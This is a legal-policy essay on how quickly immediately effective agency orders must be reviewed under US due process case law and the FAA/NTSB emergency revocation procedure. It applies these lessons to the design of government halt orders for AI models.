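# Fast review of orders that take effect before a hearing, and what it offers for AI halt orders

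## Orders that take effect first, and the hearing due process requires afterwards

An immediately effective order is an agency order that a person or company must obey on receipt, before having a hearing. US agencies use these orders to ground pilots, close mines, suspend bankers and restrict holders of nuclear licences. The recipient can object only afterwards, and much of the law in this area concerns how soon the hearing must follow. Legislators are now considering similar powers over artificial intelligence. An AI halt order is a government order to stop or restrict the training, internal use or release of an AI model. Whoever drafts such a power has to decide how soon someone other than the issuing official can review an order. A mistaken halt does most of its damage before anyone corrects it if the review comes too late, but a reviewer who acts too early may lift a sound halt without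 having understood the danger.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988) began with one such order. In December 1986 a federal grand jury indicted Mallen, the president of the Farmers State Bank in Kanawha, Iowa, for making false statements to his own bank and to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the agency that insures bank deposits. On January 20, 1987, without hearing from Mallen, the FDIC issued an order that suspended him as president and barred him from the affairs of any bank it insured. The order reached him on January 26, and from then on he could not lawfully do his job. Four days later his lawyer asked for an immediate hearing. The agency offered February 18, before an administrative law judge, an executive-branch official who hears evidence and makes the first decision in agency cases. Mallen sued instead, and on February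 17 a federal judge blocked the suspension without deciding whether he was a danger to the bank.

Two questions were open during those weeks, whether the order should stay in force for now and whether it was right. Interim review is a quick ruling on the first question, and a recipient who wins it gets a stay, which suspends the order until the case ends. Merits review is the full hearing and the decision on whether the agency had grounds for the order. A reviewer can consistently leave an order in force on the second day and overturn it in the second month, because on the second day she knows little and is mostly judging which mistake would be worse. The FDIC's procedure had no interim stage. Congress had provided for a single hearing within 30 days of the request and a decision within 60 days after that, so Mallen could have waited 90 days for the agency's first ruling.

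Procedures also differ in who has to prove what. The burden of going forward is the duty to produce some evidence first, without which the challenge fails. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker or lose the point. Congress put the burden of persuasion on suspended bankers, so Mallen had to show that his continued service was unlikely to threaten depositors or public confidence in the bank. Procedures differ too in the default on silence, which is what legally happens to the order if the reviewer misses its deadline. If the agency missed its deadline in a banker's case, the suspension continued until the agency finished.

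### Why the government may act before it listens

The US Constitution forbids federal and state governments from taking life, liberty or property without due process of law. This ordinarily means some kind of hearing first. Courts have long allowed an exception for emergencies, and the classic example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908). On October 2, 1906, Chicago health officials demanded that a refrigerated warehouse hand over 47 barrels of poultry, which they said had gone putrid, so that they could destroy it. The company refused, and the officials shut down the whole warehouse until it complied.

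The company had a decent argument that the city could have held a hearing first, since poultry keeps in cold storage and destroying the barrels would also destroy the evidence of what was in them. The justices upheld the ordinance anyway. They held that a legislature may decide that bad food is dangerous enough to seize on sight, provided that the owner can sue afterwards. Officials could act on their own finding, but if the owner sued, they would lose unless they persuaded the jury that the food had been unwholesome. The justices called the closure of the rest of the warehouse "arbitrary and wholly indefensible". The owner's lawyer had not pressed that point, so the court did not rule on it, but the remark is useful to anybody drafting an AI halt order because it suggests that the power to act first covered the dangerous barrels and did not obviously extend to everything else the company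 did.

*Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950) stated the exception more generally. The statute let officials act against products that were dangerous to health or materially misleading to buyers. The U.S. Supreme Court held that where only property rights are at stake, it is enough that the owner gets a hearing and a judicial determination "at some stage", and it repeated the passage in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981). The limitation to property matters for AI because a ban on releasing a model may also restrain speech, and courts are stricter about restraints on speech. The phrase "at some stage" is also very loose, and read literally it would permit a hearing years later.

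*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) supplied the method that courts now mostly use to tighten it. Judges weigh three factors, which Justice Scalia applied in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gilbert v. Homar* (1997):

1. the private interest that the government's action affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistake, and how much an additional safeguard would reduce that risk;
3. the government's interest, including what the additional safeguard would cost it.

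There is no formula for weighing the private interest, the risk of error and the government's interest against each other. Suppose the Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses pilots, revokes an airline pilot's certificate with immediate effect. The private interest is the pilot's livelihood, one of the weightiest property interests. The risk of error depends on the evidence. Hearing from the pilot first would seldom change an order based on a laboratory test, but it might well correct one based on an inspector's opinion of the pilot's judgment in bad weather. The government's interest is in protecting passengers' lives, and holding the hearing first would mean letting the pilot fly until it was over. The danger to passengers usually decides the matter, so the agency may ground the pilot before the hearing. The *Hodel* opinion cites *Air East v. National Transportation Safety Board*,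 a 1975 appeals court decision, as having upheld emergency action on air safety for this sort of reason.

But the balance changes once the pilot is grounded. The agency has contained the danger and loses little by explaining itself quickly, while the pilot loses pay every day. The same three factors that excused the lack of a hearing before the order now favour a fast one afterwards (Congress gave pilots an interim ruling in five days and a final decision in sixty). I think the most important lesson from the case law for AI is that an emergency that justifies issuing an order without a hearing doesn't by itself justify keeping it in force without one.

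### How prompt the later hearing must be

The strictest ruling concerned New York's harness racing rules. On June 22, 1976, Be Alert, a horse trained by John Barchi, finished second at Monticello Raceway. Two days later an official told Barchi that a test had found a drug in the horse's urine. Barchi denied knowing anything about it, and two lie-detector tests supported him. On July 8 the racing steward suspended Barchi's licence for 15 days, starting on July 10. State law entitled Barchi to a hearing but set no date for it, gave the racing board 30 days after the hearing to decide, and ruled out a stay of the suspension in the meantime.

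In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court held that New York could suspend a horse trainer before a hearing, but that its procedure after the suspension violated due process. The state could suspend first because the testing official's finding gave probable cause and the racing rules presumed a trainer negligent unless he rebutted it. But a trainer in Barchi's position was as likely as not to serve all 15 days before the state had to prove anything, and the state offered no reason for the delay. The Court required a hearing that would "proceed and be concluded without appreciable delay". Because the hearing must also be "concluded" promptly, a statute that sets a date for the hearing but not for the decision has the same defect as New York's.

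Four justices, in a separate opinion by Justice Brennan, explained the harm in more detail. When a trainer loses his licence, even briefly, the owners move their horses to someone else, often for good. If a short suspension does irreparable damage, the first decision is in practice final, so the full hearing has to come before the suspension or immediately after it takes effect. Brennan also noted that 16 days had passed between the positive test and the suspension, which was hard to reconcile with the state's claim that it could not wait. An AI developer could make both arguments. Its customers may leave during a halt of a few weeks, and an agency that held a worrying test result for two weeks before acting would find it hard to justify the halt as an emergency measure.

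In *Mallen*, by contrast, a unanimous Court held that the banker's procedure was constitutional on its face and that even the full 90 days would usually be acceptable. Justice Stevens wrote that how long a delay the government can justify depends on how important the private interest is and how much delay harms it, the government's reason for the delay, and how likely it is that the first decision was mistaken. He also argued that a faster decision might not help the banker, a point that recipients of such orders tend to overlook. Because Congress had set a low threshold for suspension, an agency in doubt would probably leave the suspension in place, and a banker who forced a decision in a week might just lose sooner. The public also had an interest in a careful decision.

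The Court accepted a 90-day wait for Mallen but not an open-ended one for Barchi, partly because Barchi faced a fixed penalty that could run out before anyone heard him. Mallen's suspension would last until his criminal case ended, so a hearing in the third month could still help him. The indictment mattered more. A grand jury, independent of the FDIC, had already found probable cause that Mallen had committed a crime of dishonesty, and Stevens called the resulting low risk of error perhaps the most significant factor. An AI halt order will often have no such independent finding behind it. If the agency's own evaluators run the test, interpret it and recommend the halt, nobody outside the agency has looked at the evidence, and *Mallen* is weak support for making the developer wait 90 days. It would be better support if an independent laboratory had reproduced the result first.

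The banking statute Congress wrote in 1966 gave suspended bankers no hearing, before or after suspension. In 1976, a three-judge court held that an Illinois bank president's suspension under the statute was unconstitutional. Congress responded two years later by adding a standard for suspensions and the 30- and 60-day limits. The Constitution required a prompt hearing but did not set those specific limits.

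Under *Gilbert v. Homar*, the permissible wait can also shrink while a case is under way. On August 26, 1992, Pennsylvania state police arrested Richard Homar, a police officer at East Stroudsburg University, in a drug raid and charged him with a felony. The university suspended him without pay the same day. The charges were dropped on September 1, but the university kept the suspension in force and did not hear his side until September 18. The U.S. Supreme Court found no fault with the original suspension. As the UNC School of Government explains the reasoning, the arrest and charges had already served the purpose of a prior hearing, which is to make sure that reasonable grounds exist. Once the charges were gone, however, the risk of error rose substantially, and the Court sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether the 17-day wait that followed was too long. The basis for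 an AI halt order could easily disappear in the same way, for instance if a laboratory withdrew the evaluation on which the order rested. A single review at a fixed date would miss that, so the recipient needs some way to ask for another review when it happens.

In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), a case about school suspensions of up to ten days, the U.S. Supreme Court set a vaguer deadline. A school may remove a dangerous student at once but must then hold the hearing "as soon as practicable".

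### Five days for a closed mine

*Hodel* is the closest of these cases to an AI halt, because the orders in it stopped a business activity based on an inspector's prediction. In 1972 a dam of coal waste collapsed near Buffalo Creek, West Virginia, killing 124 people and leaving 4,000 homeless. Congress had such disasters in mind when it passed the Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977. The Act requires the Secretary of the Interior, acting through inspectors, to close all or part of a surface coal mine immediately on finding a violation that endangers the public or threatens significant, imminent environmental harm.

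The mine operator then has several routes, on different clocks:

- It can ask the Secretary for temporary relief, which is interim review. The U.S. Code requires a written request with a detailed statement of reasons, and the Secretary must grant or deny it within five days of receiving it.
- If the Secretary refuses, the operator can take the refusal to court.
- The order expires by itself after 30 days unless the government has held a public hearing at the mine or close enough to visit it.
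- The operator can also seek a formal hearing on whether the order was justified, which is merits review, and can appeal the result to a court.

A federal trial judge in Virginia thought this inadequate. He held that the criteria for closing a mine were too subjective, pointing to a company that had suffered significant losses from three closure orders that reviewers later overturned. He also held that five days was too long and that the Secretary should answer within 24 hours. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed him on both points. It held that the statute and regulations defined the danger specifically enough, in part through the test of whether a rational person would expose himself to it for as long as it took to fix. The Court took the three overturned orders as evidence that review was working. It said in a footnote that the result might differ if an agency's record revealed a pattern of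 abuse, but that three reversals fell far short of such a pattern.

On the deadline, the justices observed that five days was a maximum, that no operator had shown harm from it, and that nobody had offered evidence that the department could answer faster. They concluded that the trial judge had merely replaced Congress's policy choice with his own. The holding is narrow, because the mining companies had attacked the statute on its face, before most of them had received any order. The Court did not decide that five days would be soon enough for every closed mine, or that the Constitution requires an answer within five days. The decision does suggest that judges will be reluctant to shorten a deadline that a legislature has chosen. Developers who want a 24-hour ruling on AI halts should give the legislature evidence that it is feasible, since the mining companies failed in court without such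 evidence.

The effect of a deadline also depends on what happens when the reviewer misses it. In *Mullins Coal Co. v. Clark* (1985), the Secretary failed to answer within the five days, and a federal court in Virginia held that the company could stop pursuing remedies inside the agency because doing so had become futile. The ruling let the company go to court but did not reopen the haul road that the order had closed. Under the opinion, a company seeking to block a closure order still had to meet the Act's own conditions for temporary relief. So when the Secretary missed the five-day deadline, the company could turn to a court but the order stood until a judge acted, whereas the 30-day rule ended the order automatically. Congress put these opposite defaults into one statute, and a drafter of AI halt orders could do the same.

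### Is interim review a right?

None of these cases decided whether the Constitution requires a quick interim ruling in addition to a prompt full hearing. The U.S. Supreme Court took up that question in *Culley v. Marshall* (2024), a dispute about seized cars. Halima Culley had lent her car to her son, and Lena Sutton had lent hers to a friend. In February 2019 Alabama police arrested both drivers on drug charges and took the cars. The state sued to keep the cars permanently (civil forfeiture) within 10 days in one case and 13 in the other. Both women eventually recovered their cars as innocent owners, Culley after about 20 months. They argued that Alabama should have held an early hearing on whether it could keep the cars while the forfeiture cases were pending.

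The Court disagreed by six votes to three. It held that due process requires a timely forfeiture hearing but not a separate preliminary one. To judge timeliness, courts look at the length of the delay, the reason for it, whether the owner pressed for a hearing, and whether the delay did harm. The owners had not pressed hard for a hearing. Culley took six months to answer the state's complaint and another year to raise the defence that won her case. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the preliminary hearing they wanted would have been an earlier version of the forfeiture hearing, and that their real complaint was about delay, which the timeliness rule already covered.

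There is a fairly strong case for reading *Culley* broadly, which would leave interim review of an AI halt entirely to legislatures. Kavanaugh's point about speed does not depend on the property being a car. An interim ruling adds little when the merits review is quick, and the remedy for a slow review is to speed it up. He also wrote that the *Mathews* balance would give the same answer. The older cases fit this reading. Barchi won a right to one prompt hearing that would settle the matter, the Court upheld the procedure Mallen challenged although it had no interim stage, and in *Hodel* it upheld the five-day ruling without holding that Congress had to provide it. *Culley* expressly leaves legislatures free to add preliminary hearings, as several states have.

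On the other side, the majority relied heavily on two earlier forfeiture cases and on a practice of seizing goods that goes back to the customs law of 1789, and AI halts have no such history. A halt also differs from a seizure. When a federal court upheld mine closures in 1980, it reasoned, according to ELR's *Concerned Citizens of Appalachia v. Andrus*, that the government was temporarily stopping a dangerous activity and was not taking physical control of property. That distinction helped the government then, but a developer could now use it to argue that a precedent about seized property does not govern its case. Kavanaugh also confined the opinion, in a footnote, to preliminary hearings in civil forfeiture. And Alabama's car owners had other ways to seek the return of their cars while they waited, including a bond at double the car's value, which Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, listed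 among the features that a court should weigh separately for each scheme. A developer under a halt order may have nothing comparable, since a bond would not make a dangerous model safe.

The developer's best argument, though, comes from *Barchi*. If the merits decision takes a year, and the halt has destroyed most of the project's value by the third month, the interim ruling is the only hearing that comes in time to matter. *Culley* does not really answer this, because it assumes that the main hearing is timely. On the most plausible reading, a legislature may leave out interim review if it makes merits review fast, and each month it adds to the merits stage strengthens the recipient's claim to earlier review. A statute that required a full decision within 60 days, with no earlier review, would probably survive, but one that allowed an open-ended merits case with no interim ruling would be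 at serious risk of being held unconstitutional.

Justice Gorsuch's concurrence, which Justice Thomas joined, complicates the prediction. Gorsuch would not apply the *Mathews* balance when the government takes private property. He would require the government to win a trial first, and would allow only exceptions that have a long history. He also noted that delay can help an agency, because even innocent owners settle. An agency defending an AI halt before these two justices would do better to argue from old powers over dangerous nuisances, such as Chicago's power over the poultry, than from the importance of AI safety.

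### What the drafter still has to choose

The Constitution therefore sets only a few requirements. The agency may act first when the danger is urgent and something more than its own suspicion supports the order. The recipient must then get a hearing and a decision early enough to make a practical difference, and eventually access to a court. No case sets a general deadline in days. The Court has upheld five days for an interim ruling on a closed mine and 90 days for a full decision when an indictment supported the order, and it has rejected a 15-day penalty that came with no deadline for review. To decide where an AI halt falls in that range, a drafter has to estimate how long the halt can last before a ruling in the developer's favor is worth nothing. The estimate may differ between a training run, which the developer can perhaps resume from a saved copy, and a release, where rivals may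 take the market during the delay.

The cases leave just as much freedom over who conducts the review. Congress gave the five-day mining decision to the Secretary, whose own department had issued the order, and the FDIC decided its own suspensions. The courts struck down neither arrangement, although Sotomayor noted that *Culley* leaves recipients free to challenge the lack of a neutral adjudicator at an initial hearing.

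The standard of review is also open, including who bears the burden of proof. Chicago's officials had to prove to a jury that the poultry was bad, while Mallen had to prove that he was harmless and had no guaranteed right to call witnesses. A legislature could put the burden on the agency or the AI developer, or split it by stage. The developer would first have to show why the halt should be lifted for now, and the agency would have to prove at the full hearing that it was right to order the halt.

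## Aviation: a ruling in five days and a final decision in sixty

Congress made most of these choices for aviation in one section of Title 49 of the U.S. Code. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues the certificates that pilots, mechanics, airlines, repair stations and aircraft manufacturers need, and it can suspend or revoke them. The holder can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (the Board), a separate agency with five members. An ordinary appeal suspends the FAA's order, so a pilot can keep flying until the case ends. But if the FAA tells the Board that there is an emergency and that safety requires the order to take effect immediately, an appeal does not suspend it. In return, the holder gets an interim ruling within five days on whether there is an emergency, and a final decision within sixty.

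### From the order to the first ruling

The recipient must first surrender the certificate as the order directs, according to NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals*, the Board's guide for recipients. The Board's procedural rules, eCFR's *Rules of Practice in Air Safety Proceedings*, give the recipient two days after receiving the order to petition against the emergency finding. Congress set that limit and the Board cannot extend it. The petition can be a letter and need not give reasons, but an administrative law judge will dismiss it if a copy of the order is not attached. If the petition gives reasons, the FAA has two days to rebut them. The judge rules in writing within five days after the Board receives the petition. There is no hearing, though the judge may ask both sides for more information. The order stays in force in the meantime.

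The Board's rules exclude weekends and holidays from both the 48-hour and 5-day limits, though Congress didn't mention weekends when it set them. A pilot who receives an order on a Friday can petition until Tuesday, and the judge then has until the following Tuesday, eleven days after the order arrived. Even if the pilot petitions on the first day, the ruling can take a calendar week.

Congress did not specify what happens if the Board misses a deadline. Under the statute the order is suspended only if the Board finds that no emergency exists, so on that wording a missed five-day deadline leaves the FAA's order in effect. Nothing in the section ends the order if the Board fails to reach a final decision within sixty days.

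### The full case

Merits review runs on its own timetable, which is much shorter than the one for ordinary appeals.

| Step | Immediately effective order | Ordinary order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Petition against the emergency finding | 2 working days after receipt | Not needed, since an appeal suspends the order |
| Ruling on the petition | 5 working days after the Board receives it | None |
| Appeal against the order itself | 10 days after service | 20 days after service |
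| FAA's complaint | 3 days after it receives the appeal or after service of the ruling on the petition, whichever is later | 10 days after service of the appeal |
| Recipient's answer | 5 days | 20 days |
| Hearing before a judge | Within 30 days of the appeal | A reasonable date, normally with 30 days' notice |
| Notice of appeal to the full Board | 2 days after an oral decision | 10 days after an oral decision |
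| Appeal brief | 5 days after the notice of appeal | 50 days after an oral decision |
| Reply brief | 7 days | 30 days |
| Final decision | 60 days after the appeal | No limit in the Board's rules |

Suppose an order reaches a pilot on a Monday and everyone uses all the time allowed. The pilot petitions on Wednesday, and the petition also counts as an appeal, which starts the 30-day and 60-day periods. The judge rules the following Wednesday (day 9). The FAA's complaint, essentially its order refiled as a pleading, is due on day 14, and the pilot's answer is due on day 21. Both dates are Mondays because the original deadlines fall on Saturdays. The hearing must take place by day 32, which leaves eleven days after the answer to finish preparing. If the loser appeals, the last brief arrives around day 49, and the Board has two weeks to decide.

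The hearing typically lasts a day or two. Witnesses testify, the FAA has the burden of persuasion, and the judge announces a decision orally at the end. The Board is not bound by the FAA's view of the facts. So about a month after the order, a judge outside the FAA has properly tested its allegations, which is quick for a contested case with live witnesses.

A pilot who wins at the hearing may still have to wait, because the FAA can suspend the judge's decision by filing a notice of appeal to the full Board within two days. As the rules are worded, a pilot who lost the petition and then won the hearing would stay grounded until the Board ruled. The Board's guide for recipients omits this and simply states that the judge's decision will determine whether they get the certificate back. A drafter who wants a developer's win at the hearing to lift an AI halt at once should say so expressly.

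### Why Congress added the interim ruling

The sixty-day limit is older than the five-day one. Before April 2000 the Board could decide whether an emergency order was justified but could not suspend it while deciding. A recipient who wanted a stay had to go to a federal appeals court. *Aviation Safety* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits agencies for Congress, cites an estimate by the FAA's enforcement counsel that these courts generally ruled within five to seven working days. If that estimate was right, the 2000 reform did little to speed up the first ruling. Its supporters wanted a workable route to a reviewer who understood aviation and would examine the FAA's reasons more closely than the courts, which asked only whether the FAA had acted arbitrarily or abused its discretion.

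The campaign took its name from Bob Hoover, a famous aerobatic pilot. FAA inspectors watched Hoover perform in Oklahoma City in 1992 and reported two months later that his flying had been badly flawed. According to AVweb's *The “Hoover Dam”*, the FAA grounded him in April 1993 even though the doctors who had examined him, and a psychiatrist the agency had appointed, had found him fit. The FAA gave his medical certificate back, then revoked it at once in December. Senator James Inhofe of Oklahoma took up the cases of Hoover and Ted Stewart, an airline captain whose second emergency revocation rested partly on a falsification charge going back more than 17 years.

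Unions, airlines and private pilots all backed Inhofe's bill. *Emergency Certificate Revocations (Hoover Bill)* (2000), a brief by the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, complained that emergency cases' share of the enforcement cases the Board heard had more than doubled since 1989. The GAO, which had studied the issue at Inhofe's request, found a similar rise in the FAA's own files, from 10% of certificate actions in 1990 to an average of nearly 20% over the next seven years. Part of the rise came about because the FAA had begun handling minor violations with warning letters, so the remaining cases were more serious. But the agency had also changed what it treated as an emergency. From 1990 it generally revoked a certificate immediately whenever it concluded that the holder was unqualified, without waiting for a more pressing danger.

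In half of the 3,742 emergency cases that closed in fiscal years 1990 to 1997, the FAA issued its order more than 132 days after learning of the violation. It acted within ten days in only 4%. FAA officials replied that an inspector often does not know at first that a case is an emergency, and that some cases take months of checking records. That is a fair explanation for cases of falsified maintenance logs, and an AI regulator might say the same about a suspicious evaluation result it had to reproduce. Still, the delays suggest that an agency that took four months to build its case could usually wait a week for someone to review it.

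A 1997 version of the bill would have required the FAA to show just cause for an emergency revocation. The enacted statute has no such requirement. It lets the Board design the procedure and does not define "emergency".

### Twenty-four petitions and no stays

In July 2000 the Board issued its first rules, which used the courts' test. The judge had to accept the FAA's allegations as true and could overturn the emergency finding only if the FAA had abused its discretion. By the end of October recipients had filed 24 petitions, according to AVweb. The chief judge denied 18 and rejected the other six on procedural grounds. One of the six was late, two lacked a copy of the order, and three did not state the specific grounds that the rules then required.

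Two of the denials show the difficulty recipients faced. Esser, a charter pilot, had allegedly flown 13 paid flights in January 1999 after his medical certificate had expired. The FAA revoked his pilot certificate about a year and a half later, when he again held a valid medical certificate. The chief judge, William Fowler, agreed that "emergency" usually implies urgency but held that it can also mean a serious situation "without regard to time sensitivity". Under that reading, almost any serious charge counts as an emergency, even if the alleged conduct happened long ago.

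Baird's case seems to me the more troubling of the two. She was an aircraft dispatcher at Continental Airlines, and an FAA audit had found that her university's records did not prove she had completed the required training. When she heard of the audit in March 2000, she sent the FAA a letter with certified details of the training. She heard nothing for five months, and then the FAA suspended her certificate with immediate effect. Fowler called this "quite dismaying" but upheld the emergency finding, because he had to accept the allegation that she could not show she was qualified. The FAA already had evidence that might have cleared her, but the interim test gave it no weight. The article reports that when Fowler was asked that October what could ever justify a stay, he replied, "It would be hard to think of any".

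### The assumed-facts test

The Board changed the test in 2003 but kept the part on which Baird had lost. Under the current wording, the judge assumes that the facts alleged in the order are true and then decides whether the emergency finding was appropriate. The finding was appropriate if suspending the order during the appeal would likely compromise aviation safety.

The Board explained in the notice announcing its 2003 final rule that the abuse-of-discretion standard had been too deferential, given the Board's own expertise in aviation safety. A judge can now grant a petition because she disagrees with the FAA about the risk, even if the FAA's view was reasonable. But the Board declined to let recipients contest the facts at this stage. It called the emergency finding "essentially a judgment call" and thought that evidence should be tested in the sixty-day procedure.

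The notice also indicated that some allegations would ordinarily be enough, such as refusing a drug test, flying while impaired or flying during a suspension. The theory is that someone who defies the rules is less predictable than someone who breaks them by accident. Other cases need an individual assessment, for example when the FAA decides that an airline has had long enough to fix its problems. Delay by the FAA may occasionally be relevant but does not by itself defeat the order. The notice is thus more tolerant of delay than Justice Brennan, who had doubts about the 16 days that New York took to suspend a horse trainer.

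The FAA had argued that the petitioner should bear the burden of proof, and some commenters had argued that the FAA should. The Board took the unusual position that neither side bears it "in the traditional sense", though it expected the FAA to explain its reasons first, a duty it likened to a burden of going forward. I doubt that this eliminates the burden of persuasion. The statute requires a stay only when the Board finds that there is no emergency, so a judge who cannot decide whether there is one will presumably leave the order in force.

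The test works best when the two sides agree on what happened and dispute only how dangerous it is. Suppose a regulator halts an AI model because, in a test, it gave usable instructions for making a pathogen. The developer might answer that the model runs only on an isolated research system with no access to outside users. A judge could consider that argument while assuming the test result is true. But if the developer argued that the evaluators misread the output, the judge would have to assume they read it correctly, and the developer would lose a week in which it could have shown otherwise. I expect this second kind of dispute to be common with AI, because evaluation methods are new and experts often disagree about what a result means.

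### The objections of 2012

Pilots' groups and business aviation tried for years to remove the assumption. A coalition began lobbying the Board in 2009 (National Business Aviation Association [NBAA], 2012), and the Board asked for public comments in December 2010. It received 20 relevant comments, which it summarised in its February 2012 proposal, *Rules of Practice in Air Safety Proceedings* (NTSB, 2012).

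The Air Line Pilots Association wrote that nearly eight years under the test had been unsatisfactory. It argued that the statute requires the Board to find for itself whether an emergency exists, whereas under the rule the Board decides only whether the FAA's finding was appropriate. The Transport Workers Union wanted the FAA to show that it was likely to win the case, as a party must to get a preliminary injunction (a temporary court order while a lawsuit is pending). One law firm wanted clear and convincing evidence of danger. Another proposed that an FAA official swear to a good-faith belief in an imminent threat, after which the judge would presume the facts true unless the recipient rebutted them. Air Trek, an air carrier, cited its own experience, in which the FAA revoked its certificate by emergency order and the Board later found the case unsupported and awarded the company its legal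 fees.

The FAA asked the Board to change nothing. It argued that Congress's instructions were the same as in 2003 and that the timetable left no time for preliminary fact-finding. One of its inspectors described emergency action as a last resort against operators who keep breaking the rules.

In its final rule that October, NTSB kept the assumption, mainly for practical reasons. It had four judges for the whole country. Finding a date and a room, hearing the witnesses and writing a reasoned decision would take more than five days, and a hearing on every petition would also endanger the sixty-day limit. A telephone hearing would be quicker, but the judge could not easily tell whether a witness was lying. The shortage has not eased since. In August 2025, NTSB's *Office of Administrative Law Judges* listed three judges and a vacancy.

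These are good reasons for not holding hearings within five days, but they don't fully justify the assumption. The National Air Transportation Association had proposed, as a minimum, that the judge presume the FAA's facts true unless the recipient rebutted them. The judge could consider a rebuttal on paper, from the documents attached to the petition, and in a case like Baird's that might have changed the result. The Board wrote that it had considered alternatives, but its reasons were almost all about hearings.

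The Board was also inconsistent about the union's comparison with injunctions. In February it thought emergency reviews raised different questions from requests for an injunction. By October it described its judges' work as similar to what courts do with such requests. The resemblance is weak, because a court asks whether the party is likely to win, and a judge who assumes the alleged facts are true has already conceded much of that question.

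Recipients did gain a way to present evidence. Under the rule, the judge now "shall permit evidence, if appropriate" about whether the emergency finding was proper, and the recipient may attach affidavits and other records. The Board gave the example of a pilot who had allegedly refused a random drug test by leaving the testing centre before the process was complete. He passed a breath test, and within about three hours of giving an insufficient sample he also passed a drug test that he paid for himself. The judge considered these results and granted his petition without having to decide whether he had refused the first test, since the later results suggested he was no immediate danger even if he had. The FAA objected because, in its view, the example made the petition look like a trial on the merits. In August 2012 Congress separately required the FAA to release its investigation report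 to recipients, and removed the Board's duty to defer to the FAA's interpretation of aviation rules.

The business aviation group was still "disappointed" with the result. Its vice president, Doug Carr, claimed in NBAA (2012) that several companies with outstanding safety records no longer existed because of emergency shutdowns. He named none, so the claim is hard to check, but a small charter company could plausibly fail in sixty days without revenue.

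### How often petitions succeed

No public count of petitions filed and granted seems to exist after those first 24. The drug-test case shows that a recipient can win, but one supporter of the test told the Board in its consultation that judges upheld the FAA in the vast majority of cases. According to AVweb's *Reviewing NTSB Appeals in 2002*, certificate holders won 15 of the 61 appeals they took to the full Board that year, and the FAA won about a quarter of its own. Those figures cover a later stage and combine ordinary and emergency cases, so they don't show how often petitions succeed.

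A low success rate would not by itself show that the test is too harsh, because the FAA may choose its emergencies well. The GAO's pre-reform figures give this some support. Of 3,742 emergency cases, the FAA dropped 170, and 52 ended in a reversal. But many recipients may never have contested the order, and an unchallenged mistake would appear in the data as a success for the FAA. The same figures suggest that the FAA was better at spotting a problem than at choosing the remedy. Of 2,311 cases that began as emergency revocations, 322 (14%) ended in only a suspension. An AI regulator could make the equivalent mistake by halting a whole model when restricting one use would have been enough, and a reviewer who can only uphold or suspend the order would struggle to correct it.

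A review procedure for AI halts should require the reviewer to publish the number of petitions, their outcomes and how long each one took. This takes almost no effort. Without such figures, nobody can tell whether the aviation procedure does much for recipients, even a quarter of a century after the reform.

### No appeal, and some orders with no petition

The judge's interim ruling is final, and neither side can appeal it to the full Board. In 2003 the Board reasoned that five days left little time for a second layer of review. It acknowledged that without appeals judges might rule inconsistently, so it adopted a partial remedy. If the case later reaches the Board on the merits, the Board may state whether it agrees with the interim ruling, and its views bind judges in future cases.

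This keeps the process fast and still produces some precedent, but it doesn't help the recipient whose petition was wrongly denied, because the case is over by then. The Board can also comment only when someone appeals the case, and even then it doesn't have to. In 2010 the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association asked unsuccessfully for either a fast appeal to the full Board or a comment whenever a party requested one.

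Some recipients cannot petition at all. An FAA regulation, eCFR's *Certificate actions appealable to the National Transportation Safety Board*, excludes:

- revocation of a person's airman certificates for a serious drug crime involving an aircraft, if the person was aboard or served as crew in connection with it;
- revocation of an aircraft's registration because the owner knowingly allowed its use for such a crime, along with the registration of any other aircraft the owner has;
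- revocation of a certificate because the holder, or someone who owns or controls the holder, dealt in counterfeit or fraudulently described aircraft parts.

A person can lose the interim ruling without being convicted of a crime. It is enough for the FAA to conclude that the person knowingly carried out the drug activity, or knowingly and with intent to defraud dealt in the fake parts. A convicted smuggler needs no quick second opinion, because a criminal court has already examined the evidence, but an outside check would be most useful when the exclusion rests on the agency's own finding. These cases have no equivalent of the independent grand jury that reassured the Supreme Court in *Mallen*.

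### Missed deadlines and the price of more time

The short deadlines bind recipients too, and the Board enforces them strictly. The law firm Shackelford describes the case of a pilot named Muriuki, who was travelling when the FAA revoked his medical certificate on April 13, 2018. The person he had asked to check his mail did not do so that week. On April 20 a medical examiner turned him away and told him to call the FAA. He called three times before an official told him, on April 25, that the agency had sent him something. He hired a lawyer the same day, and the lawyer appealed on April 27, four days late. The Board excuses a late appeal only if something outside the recipient's control kept him from knowing of the order or acting on it, and he then acted diligently. It held that Muriuki met neither condition, because his arrangements for the mail were inadequate and he should have had it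 checked on April 20.

The result seems harsh to me, and it follows partly from the rules starting the two filing periods at different times. The two days for a petition run from receipt of the order, but the ten days for an appeal run from service, so the time to appeal can expire before the recipient opens the order. An AI company with a legal department is less likely to miss its mail, but a drafter could still avoid the problem by starting both periods when a named contact at the company confirms receipt.

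Other recipients lost by trying to leave the fast procedure too late. A recipient who has appealed can waive the accelerated deadlines and move to the ordinary timetable, unless a judge or the Board decides that this would unduly burden the other side or the Board itself. The waiver does not extend a deadline that has already passed. Shackelford reports the case of Jimenez, a commercial pilot who missed the five-day deadline for answering the FAA's complaint. The FAA asked the judge to treat its allegations as admitted, and a day later Jimenez waived the fast procedure and filed an answer that would have been on time in an ordinary case. He lost without a hearing, and the Board upheld the result. Shackelford also describes Converse, who held pilot, mechanic and medical certificates. He appealed ten days late, waived the fast procedure the next day, and argued that the ordinary twenty-day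 limit now applied. The Board called this "at best, a misinterpretation" and refused to hear the appeal.

Recipients can have good reasons to waive the fast track. The FAA has often spent months on its investigation, while a recipient on the fast track has about thirty days to obtain documents, find experts and prepare witnesses. A pilot accused of falsifying years of records may well prefer to wait six months for a fair hearing than to have one next month with no hope of winning.

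But the order usually stays in force while the slower case runs. A recipient who waives the sixty-day limit after a failed petition, or without having filed one, stays grounded for as long as the ordinary timetable takes. A pilot with savings or a desk job can afford the wait more easily than a charter company with loans to pay. If the petition succeeded, the pilot is flying again and would gain from delay, so the rules allow the waiver only with the FAA's consent.

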